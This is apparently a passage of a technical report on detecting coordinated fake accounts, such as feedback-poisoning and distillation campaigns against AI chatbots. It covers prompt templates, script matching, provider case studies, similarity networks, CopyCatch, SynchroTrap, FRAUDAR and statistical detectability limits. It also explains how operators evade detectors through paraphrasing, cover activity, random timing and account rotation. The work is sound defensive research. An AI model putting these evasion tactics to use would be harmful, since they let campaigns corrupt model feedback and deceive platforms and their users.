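Operators who generate prompts automatically often use a template, a fixed text with gaps for the parts that change. An analyst can find templates by replacing names, numbers and pasted passages with placeholders before comparing prompts. "Fill in form 12 for Anna" and "fill in form 40 for Luis" then become the same text. For looser templates, a clustering algorithm can group prompts by their embeddings. The analyst can then check whether the accounts behind each group are mostly new accounts or accounts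 that send little else.

### Conversations that follow a script

Two conversations can differ in every sentence and still go through the same steps. To compare the steps, the analyst first labels each turn, using clusters of embeddings or a language model. Suppose account P asks about a form (F), asks for a shorter version (S), says the answer is wrong (W) and downvotes it (D), while account Q does the same but skips the second step. Their sequences are FSWD and FWD.

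The edit distance between two sequences of labels is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1 gives their similarity. For example, if the distance is 1 and the longer sequence has 4 labels, the similarity is 0.75. The labels don't depend on wording, so paraphrasing or translating the text doesn't change the similarity as long as the labelling is accurate.

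Short sequences are weak evidence of coordination, because any dissatisfied user asks, complains and downvotes. If only six of the 120 honest downvoted conversations on forms in three days followed the same sequence by chance, they would produce 15 identical pairs. The method needs long conversations, or several from each account.

Ariyarathne and colleagues' Twitter results suggest that the order of actions is informative. However, they compared each account only with its own past, so their results don't show how well matching scripts between chatbot users would work.

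### What AI providers have found in their own traffic

AI companies have found linked accounts by comparing prompts and outputs. The cases below involve spam, propaganda and model copying, not feedback poisoning.

Anthropic built Clio, an early system for this kind of clustering, to summarise patterns in millions of conversations without people having to read them (*Clio*, 2024). *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later study of the system's privacy, sets out the steps. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar descriptions, drops groups with few conversations or users (fewer than 50 conversations, for example), and has a model check each group's summary for personal information.

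The 300 conversations in case A could form a group large enough to keep, but a campaign of 40 would be too small. Such summaries also don't identify the accounts behind a group. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, the company runs a separate version for safety work, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts.

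In late September 2024, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompt structures to write spam for search engines. According to Anthropic, no single conversation broke the rules. Miles McCain, one of the Clio paper's authors, said in Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* that asking for keywords for a blog is fine, but doing it for free across a large number of accounts is abuse.

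Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using much larger networks, with more than 16 million exchanges in total, for distillation (copying a model by training on its answers). A typical harmless-looking prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It stood out because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all seeking the same narrow ability. The MiniMax network moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

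Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an even larger operation, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, which it attributes to Alibaba. The operators added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 each. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic soon moved to another. A detector tuned to operations of this size would probably miss Case A, which has 300 conversations in total.

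Templates also appeared in propaganda. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false political news. The program that sent the requests always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, whatever the stories were about. Another operator used a single account to supply about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic noticed signs of coordination when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes, with the tone changed for different audiences.

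OpenAI used its own records of generated text to link accounts. In an operation it named "Fish Food", one ChatGPT prompt produced seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. A provider could similarly check whether its own model wrote the comments it receives as feedback. That check fails if the campaign's operator uses another company's model or runs an open one privately. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that operators increasingly used several models.

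The cases show that shared prompts and output formats can reveal networks, but not how often they do. Companies can describe only the networks they found, and the operators in several of these cases made little effort to vary their requests.

### When every message is a fresh paraphrase

A language model can easily rewrite the same complaint 300 times. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer described fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found it because some accounts had accidentally posted messages revealing that an AI had written them. Neither Botometer, a tool that estimates how likely an account is to be automated, nor classifiers for machine-written text could distinguish the network from human accounts. The accounts' coordination was visible because they replied to and reposted one another, but chatbot users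 normally don't interact this way inside the product.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned that groups of AI agents could run such personas with little human supervision and adapt as they go. This was a forecast, and they did not measure how well detectors would work against these agents.

In *TeleTwin*, released in October 2026, Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 artificial channels among up to 195 real Telegram channels. Each artificial channel copied the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts a day promoting an invented story. The researchers varied the wording, timing, language and use of links in 20 combinations, and generated each campaign three times.

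Most of the detectors counted matching posts for each pair of channels. If channels $i$ and $j$ have $c_{ij}$ matching pairs of posts and have published $n_i$ and $n_j$ original posts, the strength of their link is

$$w_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$$

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest links. The table gives the ROC-AUC of each detector in favourable and unfavourable conditions.

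| What the detector matches | Favourable conditions | Unfavourable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 when channels copy the text | 0.36–0.53 when each channel rewords it |
| The same link within an hour | 1.00 when posts contain the link | About chance without it |
| Posting in the same two-minute periods | 0.95–0.97 when channels post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when they spread posts over six hours |
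| Similar words within six hours | 0.86–0.93 for reworded stories with distinctive names | 0.63 with only five channels |
| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one vague campaign post a day |

The detector for similar wording used TF-IDF with a cosine threshold of 0.6, and the detector for similar meaning used multilingual embeddings with a threshold of 0.85. The embedding detector found campaigns with four posts a day even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

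The results for one post a day are worse than the ROC-AUC suggests. Among the ten channels with the highest scores, on average one belonged to the campaign when the channels paraphrased the story, and 0.3 when each retold it in its own style. If only the campaign posts match, a channel with ten cover posts and one campaign post a day has a link of about 1/11 with each partner, so the formula gives it a score of about 0.45. A tenth of the real channels studied scored above 0.44 in a week without any planted campaign, which explains why so few campaign channels reached the top ten.

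Fake accounts with little cover activity are easier to find. Suppose each account in case A attaches comments to all eight of its ratings, and each of its two daily comments about forms matches both comments about forms that every other fake account writes that day. Each pair of accounts then has 12 matches in three days, which gives a link of 12/8, or 1.5, and each account scores 7.5. In practice, few ratings come with comments, so the analyst would have to compare prompts instead. Matching prompts are weaker evidence because many honest people ask the same thing.

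The cover posts may have made the planted campaigns somewhat easier to detect. One language model wrote them all in response to the same day's headlines, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that they may be less varied than real posts. Some of the matches could therefore come from similarities between cover posts rather than between campaign posts.

Lowering the threshold to catch quiet campaigns mostly produced false alarms. To find 80% of the channels in the campaign that was hardest to detect, the embedding detector had to flag 16.6% of real channels. It flagged 30% of real channels that promote alternative views of geopolitics and 29% of those that compile public intelligence reports, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. These percentages are rough because some groups were small, with only eight Israeli channels. Channels that repeat the same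 sources seem especially likely to be wrongly flagged.

The researchers also planted campaigns in a simulation where language models ran the honest channels. Embeddings had found the paraphrased campaign perfectly among real channels, but in the simulation their ROC-AUC was only about 0.6. This was partly because the campaign channels published more cover posts, about 45 a day instead of ten. The larger cause was that the same model wrote for every channel, so the typical honest channel scored about 40 times higher than in the real data. If honest users increasingly ask AI tools to write their prompts and complaints, honest accounts in a feedback stream could also start to score higher.

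### What rewording does not hide

The synchrony results in *TeleTwin* demonstrate that coordinated timing remains detectable when posts are paraphrased. Operators can remove this signal by waiting, but some don't. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes X accounts that posted varied false claims about the theft of their ChatGPT data. OpenAI's models did not appear to have written these posts, so the company had no generated text to match. It concluded that the accounts were probably connected to a second network because they reposted that network's content, and accounts from both networks quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours.

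Mistakes can survive too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they spoke Russian. But an article on the website they promoted called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. Such clues can help an investigator who is already suspicious, but they are too rare for an automatic detector and could also cast suspicion on honest people who write in a second language.

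The target and the stance are harder for an operator to change, because the campaign exists to push particular answers in a particular direction. *TeleTwin* supports using a shared target to detect campaigns, since embeddings found loud ones despite rewording and translation. It did not test stance separately, but in a feedback stream the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating records it.

An operator can still hide the target among unrelated activity. With ten cover conversations for every fake downvote, as in the quiet Telegram campaigns, case A would take 3,300 conversations instead of 300. A language model could write those prompts cheaply, but limits on free use would force the operator to slow down, pay for access or create more accounts.

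## Clustering accounts in a similarity network

Comparing accounts by their ratings or texts gives an analyst a long list of similar pairs. In case A, the 50 fake accounts form 1,225 pairs, mixed in with pairs of honest users. The list doesn't show that one operator runs all 50 accounts, so the analyst has to assemble the pairs into groups. Malkamäki and colleagues describe the usual steps, which are to connect accounts to the items they acted on, convert the result into a similarity network, remove the weak links, and look for groups among the accounts that are still linked.

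### From ratings to a network

In this example, one operator controls accounts 1 to 4, which all downvote answers about forms. Accounts 3 and 4 also give some thumbs-up ratings as cover. Accounts 5 to 8 belong to honest users who don't know each other.

| Account | Items rated |
|---|---|
| 1 | tax forms, down; visa forms, down; benefit forms, down |
| 2 | tax forms, down; visa forms, down; benefit forms, down |
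| 3 | the same three; recipes, up |
| 4 | the same three; code, up; data, up |
| 5 | code, up; data, up |
| 6 | code, up; data, up; essays, up |
| 7 | code, up; essays, up |
| 8 | recipes, up |

The table describes a bipartite graph, which has accounts on one side, items on the other, and links only between the two sides. To project it onto the accounts, the analyst drops the items and links each pair of accounts that shares at least one item, weighting the link by their similarity. Accounts 1 and 3 rated four items between them and have three in common, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.75. Of the 28 possible pairs, 13 have a similarity above zero.

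| Pairs | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.00 |
| 1–3, 2–3 | 0.75 |
| 5–6, 6–7 | 0.67 |
| 1–4, 2–4 | 0.60 |
| 3–4 | 0.50 |
| 4–5 | 0.40 |
| 4–6, 5–7 | 0.33 |
| 3–8 | 0.25 |
| 4–7 | 0.17 |

Pruning removes the links below some threshold. At 0.35, nine links remain and account 8 has none.

### Three ways to extract groups

A connected component is a set of accounts in which a chain of links connects every pair. Accounts 1 to 7 form one component here only because the link between 4 and 5 joins the fake accounts to the honest ones. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) point out in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* that single-linkage clustering produces connected components. This method repeatedly merges the two groups that contain the most similar pair of accounts, and stops at the similarity threshold. One strong resemblance is therefore enough to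 merge two large groups, however little their other members have in common.

Community detection looks for groups with many links inside and few between them. It usually maximises modularity, which compares the links inside each group with the number expected if the same accounts had linked at random:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{L} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $L$ is the total number of links, $L_c$ the number inside group $c$, and $d_c$ the number of link ends attached to its members. Treating accounts 1 to 7 as one group gives a modularity of 0. If the analyst separates accounts 1 to 4 from accounts 5 to 7, the groups contain six and two of the nine links and have 13 and 5 link ends, so

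$$Q = \frac{6}{9} - \left(\frac{13}{18}\right)^2 + \frac{2}{9} - \left(\frac{5}{18}\right)^2 = 0.29$$

No other division scores higher. A large network has too many possible divisions to check them all, so algorithms such as Leiden move accounts between groups as long as the score improves.

Dense-subgraph search looks for the set of accounts $S$ with the most links per member:

$$g(S) = \frac{\text{links inside } S}{\text{accounts in } S}$$

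A simple method removes the account with the fewest links, recalculates the score, and repeats until no accounts are left. Together, the eight accounts score 9/8, or 1.13. Removing accounts 8, 7, 6 and 5 in turn raises the score to 1.29, 1.33, 1.40 and 1.50. Removing any of the remaining four lowers it to 1, so the method returns accounts 1 to 4, the highest-scoring group.

All three methods give different answers at different thresholds.

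| Minimum similarity | Links left | Connected components | Groups with the highest modularity | Densest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 1–8 | 1–4 with 8; 5–7 | 1–7 |
| 0.35 | 9 | 1–7 | 1–4; 5–7 | 1–4 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1–4; 5–7 | 1–4; 5–7 | 1–4 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |

At the lowest threshold, modularity puts an honest user who likes recipes in the campaign, because account 3 used recipes as cover. The highest threshold misses account 4, because it used more cover than the others. Between these thresholds, both connected components and modularity also return a cluster of accounts 5 to 7, three honest people who use the assistant for similar things. Modularity divides up whatever network it is given, whether or not anyone in it is coordinating.

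Using the similarities as weights makes the dense-subgraph search less sensitive to the threshold. Even without pruning, accounts 1 to 4 have a total similarity of 1.05 per account, compared with 0.97 for accounts 1 to 7. An analyst can also raise the threshold gradually and record when each group breaks up, which Malkamäki and colleagues recommend over simply dividing accounts into coordinated and uncoordinated. Here the honest group loses its last links above 0.67, while accounts 1 to 3 stay together up to 0.75, a difference too small to justify accusing anyone.

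### Groups that act on the same objects at the same times

Much of this work follows Facebook's early systems for finding fake Likes. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defined suspicious behaviour as at least $n$ users liking the same $m$ Pages, with all the Likes for each Page falling within a short time window. Each Page has its own window, so promoting one Page in January and the next in July does not help an attacker evade detection. A looser version also includes users who match on most, but not all, of the Pages.

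Finding the largest such group exactly is too slow, so CopyCatch repeatedly improves a guess. It starts from a single Like and builds up a set of Pages with a central time for each. It then shifts each Page's time window to cover as many matching users and Likes as possible, and tries to replace each Page with another that covers all the same users and some new ones. Neither step can reduce the number of matching Likes, so the process eventually converges. Facebook ran an approximate version from thousands of starting points in parallel, on datasets of up to 10.4 billion Likes.

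Beutel and colleagues illustrate the effect with limits of 20 accounts, five Pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on four Pages. On each further Page, only 19 could act in any one week without completing a suspicious group. This calculation assumes a simple attack that uses every account as early as possible. Finding the best possible attack is an unsolved mathematical problem.

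Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had found in February 2013, and all 22 involved deceit. Only five consisted of fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions produced 13, and malware, stolen passwords and social engineering accounted for the other four. A browser extension could also click thumbs-down in a chatbot, so a long honest history doesn't prove that an account's latest ratings are genuine.

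In a test on artificial data, a single run found nearly all the accounts in large planted attacks and flagged no innocent ones, but it performed worse on attacks that barely met the size limits.

CopyCatch relies on people who sell Likes reusing the same accounts for many customers. The operator in case A has only one target. If the items are the three kinds of form, a rule that requires five shared items will never flag the campaign. Lowering the requirement to three would flag it, along with any 20 honest people who disliked the same three kinds of answer in the same week. Beutel and colleagues attribute the rarity of their false positives to sparse data, since Facebook had many millions of Pages and two strangers seldom like the same handful. If a chatbot provider sorts its feedback into only 100 topics, honest users are much more likely to overlap by chance.

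CopyCatch also assumes that a user can act on each item only once, which is true of Likes but not of ratings on a topic. SynchroTrap, which Cao and colleagues built at Facebook a year later, allows repeated actions. It records each action as a user, a time and an object, such as a Page or a network address. Two users' actions match if they involve the same object and happen within, say, an hour of each other. The system calculates the Jaccard similarity of each pair of users from their matching actions over a week, removes pairs below a threshold, and returns the large connected components. To save work, it compares only users who acted on the same object.

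In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns at Facebook and Instagram.

| Kind of action | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

The precision figures come from Facebook's security team, which inspected random samples of the flagged accounts. The figures are high, but they don't measure how many campaigns the system missed. Facebook also kept its thresholds secret, so a provider cannot copy them.

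SynchroTrap would link the accounts in case A if the operator ran them all in the same hour each day, because every downvote by one account would match a downvote by each of the others. If each account instead cast its two daily downvotes at random times, a typical pair would have about one match in three days, and its similarity would fall from 1 to about 0.09. Cao and colleagues argue that their system limits this kind of evasion even for an attacker with unlimited accounts, and they prove an upper bound on the number of accounts that can act on one object without detection. But for a week divided into 168 one-hour windows, the bound exceeds $10^{49}$ accounts, too high to limit attackers in practice. Deadlines and the hourly cost of machines, which the paper describes elsewhere, are probably the real constraints.

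### Hiding among popular items

Cover activity weakens any method that starts from similarities between pairs of accounts. If two fake accounts have only downvoted the same three items, their Jaccard similarity is 1. If each also upvotes ten items that the other doesn't, it falls to 3/23, or about 0.13.

Hooi, Shin and colleagues, in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, describe FRAUDAR, an algorithm from 2016 that avoids this by searching the bipartite graph directly. It looks for a set $S$ of accounts and items with a high density of links, and gives links to popular items less weight. With the usual weighting, the score is

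$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\frac{1}{\ln(d_j+5)}$$

where the sum runs over links between an account $i$ and an item $j$ that are both in the set, and $d_j$ is the number of accounts that used the item. The search starts with the whole graph and keeps removing the account or item that contributes least, as in the small example. The best set it meets along the way always has at least half the highest possible score.

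Suppose all 50 fake accounts in case A downvote all three kinds of form, and 80 accounts downvote each kind in total. Each link then has a weight of $1/\ln 85$, or 0.225. The 50 accounts and three items have 150 links and score

$$\frac{150 \times 0.225}{53} = 0.64$$

The operator can have each fake account also upvote ten popular topics as cover. Those links lead to items outside the set, so the set's density score stays at 0.64.

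Hooi and colleagues ran FRAUDAR on a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion links between followers and the accounts they followed. It found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used follower-selling services. Those tweets are good evidence about the group as a whole, but they don't explain the accounts that posted no such tweets. *HoloScope* (2017) later combined the shape of the graph with sudden spikes in activity, and reported better results than competing methods on labelled data from Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblog.

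In a feedback stream, honest users can form a denser group than a campaign does. If 1,000 people each upvote the same ten popular topics over a few months, and nobody else uses those topics, the group formed by these users and topics scores 1.43, more than twice the campaign's score. The search would therefore return it first. A provider could reduce the problem by searching only downvotes or by using narrower items than topics. It could also subtract the density of the same accounts' ratings in earlier months, since regular users' ratings would have had a similar density then.

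### Choosing what to prune

Elmas and colleagues pruned strictly to find their 11 groups in 4.5 million tweets about the war between Israel and Hamas. They built separate networks for reposted accounts, hashtags, web links, words and images, leaving out any item that fewer than five accounts had used and any account with fewer than five different items. They then kept the top 0.001% of links between accounts and merged the networks, so two accounts were connected if they shared at least one surviving link of any kind.

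The 11 groups (connected components with at least six accounts) contained only 1.1% of the 49,333 accounts that had some similarity to another account. The threshold removed all links based on hashtags, web addresses or images, which were three of the five kinds of evidence. In the smaller components, almost every account was linked to every other. Components with 16 or more accounts were sparser, so some members may have little in common with most of their group.

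The same rule would fail in the running example. The top 0.001% of all pairs is about 2,000 links, which is more than the campaign's 1,225 pairs, but the 7,140 perfectly similar pairs of honest users with a single downvote could take up all of them. Requiring five different items per account would remove those users, but it would also remove accounts P and Q from the earlier comparison of ratings, because they rated only four items each. Ranking pairs by their p-values would work better.

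*Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms* (Wohlert, Vega and colleagues, 2025) compared six pruning rules on TikTok videos from the two weeks before the 2024 European election in Germany. Three rules required a minimum number of shared actions, and three required the actions to fall within one, two or five minutes of each other. The number of shared actions was more informative than the timing, because members of the same group often posted similar videos over a longer period. For hashtags and video descriptions, the researchers chose a minimum of ten shared actions.

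The researchers chose each rule by checking which one produced the most coherent groups. That makes sense for exploration, but it favours groups that match what they already expect a campaign to look like. A provider that tuned its threshold this way could end up reliably finding people who complain about the same thing.

The TikTok study also found links that the platform had created. The app suggests popular audio tracks, and about half the users in the data had used the same track as someone else. The test for similar images also linked unrelated videos because they contained long stretches of black screen. Chatbots that offer ready-made prompts on their opening page will create the same kind of link between strangers, so a provider should remove those prompts from the data before building a network.

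### Keeping different kinds of behaviour apart

Combining all the evidence in one network lets links from frequent behaviour obscure more revealing links. An operator can exploit this by having the fake accounts give many random thumbs-up, which link them to thousands of honest users. A layered (multiplex) network avoids this by keeping separate links for each kind of behaviour. In a feedback stream, one layer could link accounts that downvote the same topics, another those that write similar comments, and a third those that share a prompt template.

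Iannucci and colleagues built such a network for social media in December 2025. In the layer for one kind of action, the link between accounts $u$ and $v$ has the weight

$$w_{uv} = \sum_k \sum_{\Delta t} \frac{e^{-\beta \Delta t}}{n_k - 1}$$

where $k$ runs over the items they share, $\Delta t$ over the gaps between their matching actions, and $n_k$ is the number of accounts that used the item. Popular items therefore count for less, as they do in FRAUDAR. The value of $\beta$ controls how quickly a match loses weight as the gap grows, and each layer has its own. The method picks the $\beta$ that gives the layer the highest modularity, so it needs no labelled campaigns. A version of the Leiden algorithm then looks for groups across all the layers at once.

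In one simulation, six fake accounts took turns being active. A single layer split them into two groups, but adding a second layer put all six in one group. The researchers also compared 20 methods on 26 datasets with labelled influence operations. Their four-layer network had the best average rank, 3.1, on a measure they designed themselves, which rewards large groups made up mostly of campaign accounts. Over all six measures, the network came second to a simpler method that linked accounts mentioning the same people at the same time.

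However, the best group found in the layered network usually missed much of the campaign, though it contained few honest accounts. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that combining layers breaks up groups that are visible in only one of them. Other studies suggest that such groups are common. Elmas and colleagues found no pair of accounts linked by more than one kind of behaviour. Wohlert and colleagues found different groups in different layers and hardly any that spanned several. So it would be a mistake to wait until a group appears in several layers before investigating it. The main benefit of layers may be that the analyst doesn't have to guess in advance which behaviour will expose a campaign.

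### Following a group as its members change

A network built from a month of feedback does not show changes within that month. If the operator in case A replaces half of the 50 accounts every week, 125 accounts take part over four weeks, and accounts from the first week never act alongside those from the third. The monthly network may show several overlapping groups, or one loose group that resembles ordinary users with a shared interest.

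Malkamäki and colleagues describe work by Tardelli and others in which each layer is instead the similarity network for one time window. The search for communities covers the whole sequence, so a group can continue as its members change. In the example, each week's group shares 25 accounts with the next, a Jaccard similarity of 25/75, or 0.33. That overlap would let an analyst trace the campaign from week to week, even though the first and third groups have no members in common.

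According to Iannucci and colleagues, the method of Tardelli and others still depends on a fixed window length and considers only reposts. An operator who replaces all 50 accounts at once also breaks the chain of shared members. The analyst would then have to connect the old group to the new one through something else they share, such as their target or the wording of their prompts.

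## When a coordinated group is too small or too faint to detect

Clustering algorithms return groups from almost any network. If a campaign is small and its accounts are only slightly more alike than unrelated accounts, those groups may have nothing to do with the campaign. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (October 2026), Iannucci and colleagues calculate how large a group has to be, and how closely its members have to match, to be detected reliably. They then compare the calculation with 26 real influence operations.

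### A block hidden in a table of scores

The calculation uses a table with one row and one column for each of $n$ accounts. Each cell contains the score of one pair of accounts, which depends on the pair's p-value:

$$Y = -\ln p - 1$$

If two accounts act independently, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The score then averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A p-value of 0.5 gives a score of −0.3, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 3.6.

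A campaign of $k$ accounts raises the scores of the pairs inside the group. An analyst who knew the members could list them first in the table and see a $k \times k$ block of high scores in the corner. Otherwise, the high scores are scattered among those of honest pairs.

The signal strength, $\mu$, is the average score in the block. Iannucci and colleagues assume that the p-values there follow

$$\Pr(p \le x) = x^{1/(1+\mu)}$$

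With a signal of 0, the campaign's p-values have the same distribution as those of honest pairs. With a signal of 1, half of the campaign's p-values are below 0.25 and 22% are below 0.05.

In the study, the p-values are based on how closely in time two accounts act on the same item. If account P downvotes an answer about tax forms at 10:00 and account Q downvotes it at 10:02, the gap is two minutes. When accounts act repeatedly, the analyst averages the gaps between each action and the other account's next one. The analyst then draws 100 new sets of times from a null model, and the p-value is roughly the share of sets with an average gap at least as short as the real one. Fisher's method combines the p-values for all the items the pair shares.

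This avoids having to choose a time window. Panayiotou and colleagues note that researchers have used windows from seconds to weeks, with no agreement on the right length. The boundaries below don't depend on timing, so an analyst could also use them with p-values for similar ratings or wording, provided those p-values are accurate for honest pairs.

### Impossible, hard and easy

Detection is impossible, in the sense used here, when the signal is below

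$$\mu_{\text{impossible}} = \min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(n/k)}{k-1}},\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,n}{k^2}\right\}$$

Below this boundary, the probabilities of a false alarm and of missing a real campaign add up to at least 0.34 for any test. "Impossible" here means that no test is reliable, although one could still be right more often than not.

Detection is easy when the signal is above

$$\mu_{\text{easy}} = \min\left\{\frac{\sqrt{n}}{k-1},\; \frac{\sqrt{2n(n-1)}}{k(k-1)}\right\}$$

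Each term belongs to a test that a computer can run quickly. The first is for the spectral test, which gives each account a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and chooses the weights that make the weighted total of the scores as large as possible. Chance alone produces a total of about $2\sqrt{n}$, and a campaign pushes it above that level only if $\mu(k-1)$ exceeds $\sqrt{n}$. The second term is for the sum test, which adds up every score in the table and checks whether the total is too high.

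Detection is hard between the two boundaries. An exhaustive search that adds up the scores of every possible group of $k$ accounts could find a campaign there, but 20,000 accounts form more than $10^{150}$ groups of 50. Even this search is proven to work only above $2\sqrt{\ln(n/k)/(k-1)}$, which for small groups is about 1.4 times the impossible boundary. Nobody has proved whether any test works between the impossible boundary and that level.

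The three regimes come from earlier work on finding a raised block in a table of random numbers. *Detection of a sparse submatrix of a high-dimensional noisy matrix* (Butucea and Ingster, 2013) established how strong the block must be for any test to detect it. *Computational barriers in minimax submatrix detection* (Ma and Wu, 2015) showed that a fast test for faint blocks would also detect small cliques hidden in a random graph. A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another. The planted clique hypothesis, which is widely believed but unproven, is that no fast algorithm can reliably detect a hidden clique with far fewer members than the square root of the number of nodes. If it is true, no fast test can reliably detect those faint blocks either. *Universality of Computational Lower Bounds for Submatrix Detection* (Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel, 2019) extended Ma and Wu's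 result to many kinds of score.

For the scores used here, the proof covers only groups of at least about $\sqrt{n}$ accounts. With 20,000 accounts, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 141, so the proof doesn't cover the 50 fake accounts in case A. For a group that small, "hard" means only that the sum and spectral tests fail.

### The boundaries in the running example

The next table applies the formulas to case A and some variations, assuming that the 600 honest ratings on the forms topic came from 450 accounts. This means that 500 accounts rated the topic during the campaign.

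| Accounts compared | Campaign accounts among them | Impossible below | Easy above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50 | 0.49 | 2.89 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.93 | 2.48 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 20,000 | 500 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Among all 20,000 accounts, the campaign becomes easy to detect at a signal of about 2.9, where the median p-value of a fake pair is 0.07. If the analyst compares only the 500 accounts that rated the topic, a tenth of that signal (0.29) is enough, and the median p-value can be as high as 0.41. Narrowing the search also removes almost all of the hard regime, which in very large tables disappears once a group has more than about $n^{2/3}$ members, or 63 for 500 accounts.

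These formulas are approximations for large groups and large tables. Solving the underlying equation numerically for the impossible boundary gives 0.50 instead of 0.49 for 20,000 accounts, and 0.24 instead of 0.28 for 500. With only ten fake accounts among 500, it gives about 0.8 instead of 0.93.

Detection is also less reliable near the boundary than the word "easy" implies. The 500 accounts form 124,750 pairs, and the sum of their scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of 353. At a signal of 0.29, the 1,225 fake pairs add about 353 to the sum, or one standard deviation. An alarm set halfway would miss the campaign 31% of the time and go off 31% of the time when there was none. Reducing each error to 2.5% with the sum test would require a signal of about 1.1. The spectral test should begin to work at about 0.46, but that figure is exact only for very large tables.

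Identifying a group's members can take a stronger signal than detecting that the group exists. At a signal of 0.35, the total for the 500 accounts would be somewhat high, but the spectral test would not yet detect the group, so the analyst might have an alarm but no reliable list of the accounts involved.

For all 20,000 accounts, however, 2.9 may be too pessimistic. Ma and Wu analyse a test that uses only the highest score in the table. Under the assumptions above, the highest of 200 million honest scores is about 18, and the highest fake score reaches that level at a signal of about 1.7. But the test relies entirely on p-values of around one in 200 million, which no null model can estimate with confidence. Iannucci and colleagues cap their scores at 20 because they have not validated such extreme values.

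### What narrowing the search requires

The alarm that narrows the search has to be independent of the scores. If an analyst selects accounts because they all downvoted forms within the same hour, then tests whether their timing is synchronised, even honest accounts would get low p-values. Guo and colleagues avoided a similar problem by settling on their evidence of distorted ratings before looking at who had given them. In case A, an analyst could use a shift in the mix of ratings to select the topic, then compute the scores from the wording of prompts. Scores based on timing are riskier after a burst alarm, because a burst brings everyone's ratings on the topic closer together in time.

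Narrowing the search also helps only if most of the campaign stays in the narrower set. If the operator spreads the 50 accounts over five topics, each topic contains ten of them among perhaps 500 accounts. Detection is then easy only above about 2.5, which is little better than the threshold for searching the whole population.

The other assumptions are harder to meet. The formulas treat the scores of different pairs as independent, which is not true of pairs that share an account. They also assume a single group of known size whose members all resemble one another equally, and a p-value for every pair. Two accounts with no item in common have no timing p-value, so Iannucci and colleagues give them a score of 0, which dilutes the signal. If only a tenth of the fake pairs share an item, an average score of 5 among those pairs yields a signal of 0.5.

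The operator also influences the signal. If the accounts vote at random times, there is no timing signal, and adding more accounts won't make the campaign detectable through timing.

### Four definitions of coincidence

A timing p-value depends on what the null model treats as chance. Iannucci and colleagues tried four null models, all of which keep the record of which account acted on which item and change only the times.

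- The uniform-modality model spreads actions evenly over the whole period in which anyone performed that kind of action.
- The uniform-account model spreads each account's actions over the period in which that account was active.
- The account-activity model keeps the date of each action and redraws the hour from the account's usual hours on that day of the week.
- The item-virality model redraws an account's times from those of everyone who acted on the same item.

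Suppose the operator in case A runs all 50 accounts between 9:00 and 9:30 every morning. This timing would be very unlikely under both uniform models, but those models would also link honest users who happen to rate answers during the same lunch break. The account-activity model corrects for shared daily habits. But if the fake accounts have no other activity, nine o'clock is their usual hour, so the model counts their being active together within that hour as normal.

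The item-virality model instead corrects for rushes to popular items, but the campaign cast 300 of the 420 downvotes on forms, so most of the timestamps in the pool come from the campaign. The problem is worst when only two accounts have acted on an item, once each. The pool then contains only their two timestamps, so every redraw places them at least as close together as they really were, and the p-value is always 1. The model would therefore not flag two accounts promoting a link that nobody else has shared.

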